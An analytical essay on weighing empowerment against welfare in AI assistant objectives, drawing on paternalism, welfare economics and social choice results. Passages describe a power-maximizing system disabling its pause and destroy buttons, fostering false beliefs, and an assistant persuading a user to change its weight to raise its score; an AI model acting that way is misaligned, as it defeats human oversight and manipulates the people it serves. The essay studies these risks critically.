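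Many people would want an assistant to be careful in this situation, but the rule is a problem because it depends on a prediction of what the person will do, not on whether they have made an informed choice. If a soft paternalist asks someone whether they understand the danger and still want to go ahead, a clear yes is a reason to stop interfering. For a power-maximizing system, the same answer is a reason to interfere more, because it makes the harm more likely.

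The system in Heitzig and Potham's model resists permanent shutdown for similar reasons. It disables the destroy button, and it also disables the pause button if the person is too likely to press either one or would lose too much power while the system was off. A more useful assistant therefore has more reason to prevent people from pausing it.

Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, because it occurs only when it increases human power by their measure. That defence will not satisfy someone who wants to live without the assistant and accepts having less power as a result. They suggest a modification that might help, which is to make the system assume that it could start acting randomly or even reducing people's power. It would then have a reason to make people less dependent on it, and they would lose less by turning it off.

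Heitzig and Potham worry that the system might foster false beliefs about how other people will behave. This is also a worry about paternalism, since Dworkin counts lying as a form of interference. Adding an inferred goal would not remove the incentive to deceive, because a false belief that makes people more cooperative can help a person attain one particular goal just as it can help them attain many.

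### Whether a system needs a model of human mistakes

The stair fence example comes from the comments on Cannell's essay. A commenter objected that people often give up some empowerment for safety. They put fences at the top of stairs, restrict the sale of dangerous drugs and design electrical sockets to keep people from touching live wires. Cannell replied that these limits empower people in the long run, because death and disability take away far more options than a fence does. Someone who arranges in advance to be unable to get an addictive drug may also end up with more options.

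Another reply questioned how a system could work this out. Rational people do not make simple, avoidable mistakes, so a system that assumes people are rational finds no benefit in protecting them from such mistakes. To find one, it needs a model of human irrationality. The commenter considered modelling irrationality a difficult and ill-defined problem that contains most of the difficulty of aligning AI.

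Cannell answered that modelling irrationality is unnecessary and usually a mistake. A child who doesn't understand the fence has a poor model of the world, but the system can calculate the child's empowerment using its own, better model. If that model predicts that the fence will prevent death or disability, the system puts it up.

The mathematics partly supports the commenter. Channel capacity takes the maximum over everything a person could do. In a deterministic world, a fence can only reduce the number of outcomes a toddler can reach, because a toddler with perfect control could always choose not to fall. To count the fence as a gain, a system has to predict what the toddler will actually do. Effective empowerment and goal-based power both use such predictions, so they no longer measure what a person could do at their best.

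Still, predicting a fall is much easier than explaining it. The system only has to predict that toddlers at the top of stairs tend to fall and that a bad fall reduces what they can do afterwards, without inferring whether the toddler wanted to fall. To that extent, Cannell is right that the fence requires no theory of irrationality.

A system with only this prediction will treat the patient like the toddler, because it predicts that the patient will refuse treatment and die, which will end their options. To protect the toddler and respect the patient, it has to recognize the fall as a mistake and the refusal as a decision. That requires separating what people want from the errors they make in pursuing it, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this can't be done from behaviour alone. The commenter's objection therefore holds for any system meant to be a soft paternalist rather than a hard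 one.

Designers can partly settle which choices are genuine by adopting conventions that people already use. They could have the system treat a choice as genuine if the person has the relevant facts, is calm and gives the same answer on different days. These rules are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said designers must supply. They are much less demanding than a full theory of what is good for people, because they concern only how somebody reached a decision, not whether it was wise.

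Cannell's advice to rely on the system's better model of the world also works less well for adults. Dworkin describes two people who jump out of a window, one because he believes he will float gently to the ground and the other because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous. A weak paternalist would restrain only the first, who is mistaken about the facts. A better model of the world helps a system recognize such mistakes, but it can't show that someone is wrong to value spontaneity. If a very capable system treated its superior knowledge as a reason to overrule people in both kinds of case, it would put every adult in the toddler's position.

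*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI designed to help people flourish, leaves open when a system may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of their longer-term flourishing. It also asks who has the standing to define flourishing, and mentions individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates. Sharma and colleagues take a firmer position, arguing that people have to discover their own values, so an assistant that replaces a user's value judgments with its own risks disempowering that user even if the intention is good.

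### How people restrict each other's choices

Whoever designs a welfare estimate has to judge what is good for other people. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, studied how people make such judgments when they can also restrict others' choices.

In their laboratory in Cologne, 303 participants acted as "choice architects". Each decided which of three payments would be available to a future participant, the chooser. A typical set was:

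- nothing today and €15 in six months
- €3 today and €10 in six months
- €5 today and €1 in six months

The architects could remove any of the three options as long as they left at least one, and their removals did not affect their own pay. They could also send the chooser a message or mark an option as inadvisable, so they didn't need to remove an option to express an opinion about it. The choosers ranked all three options without knowing which were available, then received their highest-ranked available option. Removing an option therefore could not spare them the effort of choosing or of resisting temptation.

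The architects removed the least patient option 33% of the time, the middle one 12% of the time and the most patient one 5% of the time. About 45% of them set a minimum level of patience in at least one round and never restricted choice in any other way. Another 38% never removed anything. In the rounds where architects did remove something, 65% said the smaller set was better for the chooser and 26% said it was worse, so most of the restrictions were paternalistic in Dworkin's sense.

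Economists often justify such restrictions by arguing that immediate rewards tempt people into choices they would otherwise avoid. To test whether the architects had this in mind, Ambuehl and colleagues delayed all the payments in some rounds by a week, which removed the immediate reward. The architects expected choosers to be more patient in these rounds but restricted them at least as much, so they seem to have disapproved of impatience itself.

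They did take some account of the chooser. In one part of the experiment, they learned whether the chooser was patient or impatient and whether the chooser was happy about it. They set stricter limits for impatient people who regretted their decisions than for those who were content. The largest early payment they allowed was about €0.31 lower for those with regrets.

Their own preferences had a larger effect. A few days earlier, the architects had made similar choices for themselves. Among those who ever removed options, the most patient allowed choosers to take about €1 less today than the least patient did, out of a largest possible difference of €5. So the architects restricted others in line with their own ideals. If they had been trying to save others from weaknesses they had themselves, the impatient ones should have imposed the stricter limits.

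The architects also misjudged what others wanted. The least patient architects expected choosers to take about €1.30 more today than the most patient architects expected, because people tended to assume others would choose as they would. As a result, patient architects imposed stricter limits without expecting them to affect more people. Among the most patient quarter, 30% underestimated how often their limits would change what someone got, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter.

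The experiment offers evidence about the people who would write a welfare estimate or supply the judgments for training one. Combining many people's judgments might cancel out some of the differences between patient and impatient people, but it would not remove a bias that most of them share, such as the architects' general disapproval of impatience. The experiment cannot show how an AI system would restrict people, because no machine took part and the sums of money were small. An AI system also has no savings habits of its own to project onto others.

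Recruiting designers who dislike interfering would not be enough either. In another part of the experiment, every architect had to pick a single option for the chooser. The most patient architects picked options that paid about €1.60 less today than the least patient did, and the gap barely changed when the researchers included the architects who never removed anything. A designer who has to put numbers on wellbeing faces the same kind of forced choice.

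Goal inference can start with similar errors, because the designers' beliefs about what people usually want influence its starting probabilities. But if someone keeps choosing the early payment, the inference will gradually give more weight to the possibility that they want the money now. A welfare estimate that treats impatience as a mistake will instead count those choices as further evidence that the person needs protection.

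## How the two terms should trade off

A designer who chooses the rule for combining empowerment with a welfare term decides how much wellbeing other people give up for more control. Different rules can lead to very different choices, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

### Three plans for one person

Suppose an assistant is helping a woman who is thinking of becoming a nurse. It can find her temporary work, which keeps open all eight careers she is considering. It can help her commit to nursing, which will leave her a choice of two specialities. Or it can choose her job, home and daily routine for her.

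| Plan | Welfare | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything open | 2 | 3 bits |
| Commit to nursing | 8 | 1 bit |
| Manage her life | 9 | 0 bits |

Many people would choose commitment, which is almost as good for her as management and leaves her some say. With the usual sum, welfare + λ × bits, commitment scores 8 + λ. This beats management only if λ is above 1, and beats keeping everything open, which scores 2 + 3λ, only if λ is below 3. If λ is below 1, the assistant manages her life, and if it is above 3, the assistant keeps her in temporary work.

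Designers can instead give one quantity strict priority and use the other only to break ties. If empowerment comes first, the assistant keeps everything open, even if that would make her miserable. If welfare comes first, it manages her life. Neither ordering selects commitment, because it is second best on both measures. Exact ties are also rare, so the lower-ranked quantity would hardly ever affect a decision.

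A floor on empowerment does select commitment. If the assistant maximizes welfare among the plans that leave her at least 1 bit, it rules out management, and commitment gives her more welfare than the other remaining plan. A floor on welfare also works here. If she must have at least 5 points, two plans qualify, and commitment is the more empowering of them.

### Points per bit

λ is measured in points of welfare per bit, so the range from 1 to 3 applies only to this welfare scale. If the designers multiplied all the welfare scores by ten, commitment would score highest for λ between 10 and 30. If they left λ at 2, the assistant would manage the woman's life, even though neither her life nor the three plans had changed.

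The unit of empowerment is also a matter of convention. Heitzig and Potham derive goal-based power from axioms that allow the measure to be multiplied by any positive number, and they choose to express it in bits. With natural logarithms, the range for λ would be about 1.4 to 4.3. Converting between these units is easy because a bit has a fixed meaning, but the designers have to define a point of welfare themselves, for instance as one step on a ten-point scale of life satisfaction.

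Even with both units defined, a bit may not always be worth the same to a person. Going from one possible career to two adds one bit, and so does going from eight to sixteen. A sum with a fixed λ weights these gains equally, but most people would probably care much more about the first.

Some rules avoid the need for a common unit but have other problems. For example, designers could rescale each quantity so that the worst available plan gets 0 and the best gets 1, then add the two. Commitment then scores 1.19 and the other two plans score 1 each. But suppose the assistant also considers a fourth plan, with a welfare of −90 and no empowerment. On the new scale, the differences in welfare between the original plans almost vanish. Keeping everything open now scores 1.93 and commitment 1.32, so adding a plan that nobody would pick changes the assistant's choice.

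Multiplying the two quantities gives 6 for keeping everything open, 8 for commitment and 0 for management. Changing the units doesn't affect this ranking, but changing the zero point can. If the designers add 10 points to every welfare score, the products become 36, 18 and 0, and keeping everything open ranks first. Multiplication also imposes an implicit hard constraint, because a plan that leaves a person with no power scores 0 however good it is for them.

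A floor on empowerment, set in bits, avoids both problems. The assistant uses welfare only to rank the plans that meet the floor, so the designers can multiply the welfare scores by 10 or add 10 to them without affecting its choice.

### A mistake of four points

Now suppose the assistant overestimates the welfare from management by 4 points and scores it at 13. Commitment beats management only if λ is above 5 and beats keeping everything open only if λ is below 3, so no weight makes the assistant choose commitment. It manages the woman's life if λ is below about 3.7 and keeps everything open if λ is above that. Any overestimate of more than 2 points would also rule out commitment.

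To see why, suppose we roll a die, choosing management on 1 to 4 and keeping everything open on 5 or 6. This gives an average of 1 bit, the same as commitment, and an average estimated welfare of 9.3, compared with commitment's 8. Because the mixture beats commitment on average, at any weight at least one of its two plans must beat commitment too. With accurate estimates, the mixture's average welfare is only 6.7, which is why some weights worked before.

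The table shows what each rule selects, with λ in the original units.

| Rule | Accurate estimates | Management overestimated by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, λ = 0.5 | Manage | Manage |
| Sum, λ = 2 | Commit | Manage |
| Sum, λ = 4 | Keep open | Keep open |
| Welfare first | Manage | Manage |
| Empowerment first | Keep open | Keep open |
| Most welfare with at least 1 bit | Commit | Commit |
| Most bits with at least 5 points of welfare | Commit | Commit |

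The empowerment floor works because it excludes the plan that the assistant is mistaken about. It would not help if the assistant overestimated the welfare of keeping everything open by 7 points, since that plan meets the floor.

A floor also depends on measuring empowerment correctly. Suppose the managed life includes a choice between two lunches, and the assistant counts this as 1 bit. Management then meets the floor and wins. Underestimating empowerment can be just as bad. If the assistant slightly underestimates how reliably the woman could get the speciality she wants, it may give commitment 0.9 bits. The floor then excludes commitment, leaving only the temporary work. Under a sum with λ = 2, the same error would lower commitment's score by only 0.2 points, and commitment would still win.

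The floor can also be too high for the person. With a floor of 2 bits, the assistant has to keep every option open even if the woman is certain that she wants to be a nurse. Even a floor of 1 bit would obstruct someone who wanted to devote their life to one plan with no alternatives.

### The case against giving empowerment any weight

So far, we have assumed that commitment is the right choice in this example. But if the welfare scores include everything that makes the woman's life go well, she is better off when the assistant manages her life. An objective that selects commitment then makes her worse off for the sake of something that, by assumption, does her no good.

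The economist Louis Kaplow and the legal scholar Steven Shavell turned this thought into a theorem in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001). They proved that any rule that gives weight to something besides people's wellbeing will in some cases rank one outcome above another that is better for everyone. This violates the Pareto principle, according to which an outcome is better if everyone is better off in it. Their main targets were ideas of fairness, such as the view that a punishment should fit the crime. But in a 2004 reply to critics under the same title, they also mention the view that policy should focus on people's capabilities, which inspired Heitzig and Potham's measure of power.

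Applied to empowerment, the proof has three steps:

1. If empowerment has weight of its own, the objective must sometimes prefer the more empowering of two outcomes even though everyone is equally well off in both. For example, with λ = 2, an outcome with 8 points and 2 bits scores 12, and one with 8 points and 1 bit scores 10.
2. Make everyone slightly better off in the less empowering outcome, say by 0.1 points. It now scores 10.1.
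3. The objective still prefers the more empowering outcome, although everyone is better off in the other one.

The last step assumes continuity, meaning that a tiny improvement changes the score only slightly. Any sum with a fixed weight is continuous. A floor leads to the same conflict, because under it an outcome with 8 points and 1 bit ranks above one with 8.1 points and no bits.

In *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, the law professor Howard Chang (2000) pointed out a way around the theorem. A rule that uses fairness only to break ties in welfare never makes everyone worse off, but it lets the smallest gain in welfare outweigh any amount of unfairness. Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, answered that they would not take seriously a principle that mattered only in exact ties. Applied to empowerment, Chang's rule is the welfare-first rule,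 under which the assistant manages the woman's life.

Kaplow and Shavell also showed that the conflict is unavoidable when everyone is in the same position. If all drivers are equally likely to cause an accident or to suffer one, every driver is worse off whenever fairness changes the choice of rule. In the simpler case of an assistant whose decision affects only one person, that person ends up with less welfare whenever the empowerment term changes the assistant's choice.

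Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) published a comment on the theorem. According to Kaplow and Shavell's reply, Fleurbaey and colleagues accepted the proof but argued that it did not establish welfarism in the sense used by social choice theorists, who study how to combine people's preferences into a decision. Welfarism in that sense requires first that decisions within a society depend only on how well off people are, and second that every society use the same formula for turning people's wellbeing into a decision. Fleurbaey and colleagues argued that the theorem supports the second requirement only with further assumptions.

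For example, one town might maximize its residents' total welfare, while another gives extra weight to the worst off because it has a history of excluding some residents from decisions. Each town considers only its residents' welfare when comparing options, so neither has to violate the Pareto principle, even though their formulas differ for a reason other than welfare.

Kaplow and Shavell agreed with this but thought it irrelevant, because the principles they were criticizing conflict with the first demand. An empowerment term also conflicts with it, because it makes an assistant choose between two outcomes for the same person partly by how many bits of empowerment each provides. Fleurbaey and colleagues did not dispute the theorem for such cases. Two other replies defend an empowerment term better.

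### Control as part of a good life

One reply is that control may itself make a person's life better. If the woman would hate having every decision made for her, or if running her own life is part of what makes it good, then management may not deserve 9 points.

Gustafsson discusses an example of Sen's that supports this. Two people go without food. One has nothing to eat, while the other is fasting for religious reasons and could eat at any time. Sen thinks the second person is better off, although both are equally hungry. Gustafsson notes that one could also describe this as a difference in what they end up with, since a person can fast only if they could have eaten. Similarly, running one's own life is something a person does, and it requires having choices.

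There is some evidence that people value freedom in this way. In *Freedom Counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries. Participants compared 15 pairs of menus in a scenario about choosing a hospital. For each pair, they said which menu offered more freedom, which had the best option and which was better overall. The researchers focused on cases where one menu offered more freedom but the other's best option was at least as good. If a participant still judged the freer menu better overall, the researchers concluded that the participant valued freedom for its own sake. More than 80% of participants favored the freer menu in at least one of these cases, and they did so in 48% of these cases.

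Participants' answers had no consequences for them, and the survey doesn't show how many points one bit is worth. In about half of the relevant cases, participants did not rate the freer menu as better overall, so a single weight would probably suit many people badly. For some people, the weight may even need to be negative. Ferreira and colleagues cite an experiment by Toussaert in which more than a quarter of participants preferred to have tempting options removed. They also cite an experiment by Le Lec and Tarroux in which participants valued a menu less than its best item alone, possibly because they feared choosing wrongly.

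If control is part of welfare, an objective can reward it without violating the Pareto principle. But then λ has to match how much control adds to the person's life, and W has to leave that contribution out. If W comes from reports of life satisfaction, those reports probably already reflect how people feel about their freedom, so an empowerment term would count it twice.

### Estimated welfare and actual welfare

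The other reply is that the theorem concerns people's actual welfare, while an AI system has only estimates of it. An objective that accepts slightly lower estimated welfare in return for more empowerment may therefore produce more actual welfare.

Suppose the assistant considers ten different ways of managing the woman's life. Each would actually give her 7 points, one less than commitment, but each estimate is equally likely to be 2 points too high or 2 points too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of the ten gets an estimate of 9. An assistant that maximizes estimated welfare will therefore almost certainly choose an overestimated plan, which gives her 7 points. With λ = 2, commitment scores 10, so the assistant chooses it and she gets 8 points.

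Kaplow and Shavell could answer that the assistant should correct its estimates instead. If it knows that the best-looking of ten plans is probably overrated, it can lower its estimate for that plan. This is a good answer if the designers know roughly how large the errors are. If they don't, an empowerment term is a crude substitute, because it penalizes plans that reduce control whether or not they are overrated.

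Still, errors tend to do more harm in plans that take control away, because the person can't correct them. Suppose commitment and management each have a 30% chance of failing and giving her nothing. If nursing makes her unhappy, she can switch to other work worth 6 points, but if management fails, she is stuck with it. Commitment is then worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4 points on average, and management 0.7 × 9 = 6.3. A complete welfare estimate would include the benefit of being able to switch. An estimate that ignores the system's mistakes omits this benefit, and an empowerment term can partly make up for the omission.

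The two replies therefore lead to different weights. As the estimates improve, λ should fall towards zero if the empowerment term only protects against errors in them, but not if it represents the value of control to the person.

### Ranking menus by freedom and preference

Economists found a related conflict when they tried to rank menus both by the freedom they offer and by how well they satisfy a person's preferences. Sen had suggested using preferences to supplement comparisons of freedom. In simple terms, such a ranking has to meet three requirements:

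- If one menu contains everything on another and something more, it ranks higher, because it offers more freedom.
- If neither menu contains the other, the one whose best item the person prefers ranks higher. If the person likes the best items equally, the menus rank equally.
- The ranking is transitive. For example, if two menus are both as good as a third, they are as good as each other.

Suppose a person likes fish and pasta equally and would never choose salad over either. Then a menu of fish is as good as a menu of pasta. A menu of fish and salad is also as good as a menu of pasta, because its best item is still the fish. By transitivity, the menu of fish and salad must be as good as the menu of fish alone. But under the first requirement the larger menu is better, so no ranking can satisfy all three requirements.

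In a 1994 working paper, the economist Nicolas Gravel proved that a ranking of this kind is transitive only if, among the menus compared, the ones that offer more freedom are always the ones the person's preferences already favour. In the example, adding salad would have to give the person something they liked better than fish. Freedom would then be valuable only as a means of getting something better. Gravel also showed that a weaker kind of consistency holds without this condition. If one menu is strictly better than a second and the second is strictly better than a third, then the first is strictly better than the third.

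*Ranking opportunity sets on the basis of their freedom of choice* (Gravel, 1998) extended the argument to preferences over both the menu a person faces and the item they choose from it. Under such preferences, fish chosen from a long menu can be better than fish from a short one. These preferences can value larger menus and still agree with the person's ranking of the items, but Gravel proved that they can then be transitive only if freedom has no intrinsic importance.

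A hybrid objective that gives every menu a score is transitive, so it must violate one of the other requirements. If fish and pasta are worth 8 points each, welfare + λ × bits gives 8 to either one alone and 8 + λ to fish and salad. Adding salad therefore makes the fish menu score higher than the pasta menu, which violates the second requirement. If the person liked pasta slightly more, so that it was worth 8 + λ/2, the system would still choose the menu of fish and salad, and the person would leave the salad and eat the fish, which they like less than pasta.

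So Gravel's results show that designers who value freedom for its own sake have to accept some outcomes that a person likes less, but they don't make a weighted sum inconsistent. Designers can avoid this conflict if they include the empowerment term only because the system may be wrong about what people like. In that case, as in Kreps's model, the salad adds to the menu's expected welfare if there is some chance that the person will want it.

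### When people care about each other's choices

In 1970 Sen proved that even a small amount of personal liberty can conflict with the Pareto principle. His example has a prude, a lewd person and one copy of a book. The prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it than let the lewd person be corrupted by it. The lewd person would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it than let it go unread.

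| Outcome | Prude's welfare | Lewd person's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the book | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The prude reads it | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| The lewd person reads it | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Sen's condition of minimal liberty lets each person settle at least one matter that concerns only them, such as whether they themselves read the book. The prude prefers not to read it, so "nobody" must rank above "the prude". The lewd person prefers to read it, so "the lewd person" must rank above "nobody". But both would rather the prude read it than the lewd person, so by the Pareto principle "the prude" must rank above "the lewd person". The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome society chooses, another ranks higher.

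(The numbers in the table are only an illustration. Sen's proof uses nothing but the order in which each person ranks the outcomes.)

An assistant that maximizes total welfare would make the prude read the book, which gives 5 points and leaves neither person a choice. If it let each of them decide, the lewd person would read it, for a total of 3. Each person's choice counts as 1 bit, so letting them decide scores 3 + 2λ, and the assistant prefers this if λ is above 1. Both people would then be worse off than if it had made the prude read, as Kaplow and Shavell's theorem predicts.

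Yet it seems right to let them decide. The case for making the prude read depends on what each wants the other to do, and many people would not count such wishes as a reason to force a book on anyone. The example is therefore a good reason not to treat the Pareto principle as decisive, at least if welfare includes satisfying all of a person's preferences.

Chang proposes a different solution, in which people can waive their rights. The prude has a right not to read the book, but may agree to read it if the lewd person agrees not to. The prude has a reason to make this deal only if the lewd person could otherwise read the book, which wouldn't be the case if it were in a language the lewd person couldn't learn. So the choice between the prude reading the book and nobody reading it depends on whether a third outcome, the lewd person reading it, is possible. Kaplow and Shavell consider this kind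 of dependence illogical, while Chang considers it a natural result of taking waivable rights seriously.

An assistant could follow Chang's approach by leaving people in control by default and proposing an exchange without imposing it. It would be allowed to manage the life of the woman choosing a career if she asked it to, but not because it estimated that doing so would give her one more point.

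Agreements of this kind can be hard to keep. Once the lewd person has given the book away, the prude would rather not read it. If the lewd person expects this, they won't agree to the deal unless the prude can make an enforceable promise. A right to waive one's freedom is therefore sometimes useless without a right to make the waiver binding.

### Who should set the balance

If designers set λ, everyone can find out its value and argue about it, but the designers have to choose it before they know who will use the system. Suppose they set it to 2, so that the assistant helps everyone in the woman's position commit. Someone for whom control is worth 0.5 points per bit would have been half a point better off with management. Someone for whom it is worth 4 points per bit would have been 2 points better off keeping everything open. Designers may also choose the weight that suits themselves, as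 the architects in Cologne did with their limits.

The system could instead set the weight λ according to its confidence in its own estimates, but an assistant that is sure management is worth 13 points would then reduce λ just when the woman needs the protection. It would be safer to let the system raise λ when it is unsure, but not lower it below a minimum set by someone else, however confident it is.

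The person is usually in the best position to say how much control matters to them. An assistant could ask whether they want it to book a doctor's appointment or show them the available times, rather than ask them for a number. It could also use different weights for medical appointments and career decisions. However, many people will keep the default setting, so the designers' choice of default will still matter a good deal.

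The assistant might also influence the person's answer. If its objective uses the woman's most recent choice of λ, its best available score is 10 at λ = 2 and 32 at λ = 10, so it could triple its score by persuading her to care more about keeping her options open. Designers can remove this incentive by having the system judge the effects of its advice using the λ in force before it gave the advice.

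Letting the person change the balance later also changes management's score in the example. Management scored 0 bits because the woman couldn't end it. If she can end it on any morning, she has at least 1 bit every day, because she can choose to continue or stop. Management then scores 9 points and 1 bit, which beats commitment at every weight and meets the floor. An assistant that manages someone's life at their request, and stops when they tell it to, is much less worrying than one they can't dismiss.

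The way out has to be usable. After ten years of management, the woman may have no savings, no friends of her own and no idea how to find a job. Her ability to stop would still count as 1 bit of channel capacity, but it would add less to her goal-based power if she could attain hardly any goals after stopping. To keep the way out usable, the assistant would have to help her maintain the skills and contacts she would need on her own.

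There are good reasons to let a person give up the way out too, as the addict and the prude illustrate. An assistant that refused every such request would be overriding people to protect their freedom. But someone who later wants to be released may have learned something they didn't know when they committed, and a permanent commitment leaves them no way to act on it.

Human institutions often deal with this by making people wait. Catholic religious orders require a novitiate and then several years of temporary vows before anyone can take permanent ones. The law also allows exceptions to many binding promises, for example through bankruptcy and divorce, whereas an AI system that enforced a promise exactly as written would allow none.

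A reasonable compromise is to let people lower the floor for themselves for a limited time, after a delay and only if they confirm the choice on different days. The woman could then hand over her finances for six months without being able to take them back on impulse, but she could not permanently give up control of her life. People could still take lifelong vows. The assistant could help a man enter a monastery, as long as it did not agree to stop him from leaving.
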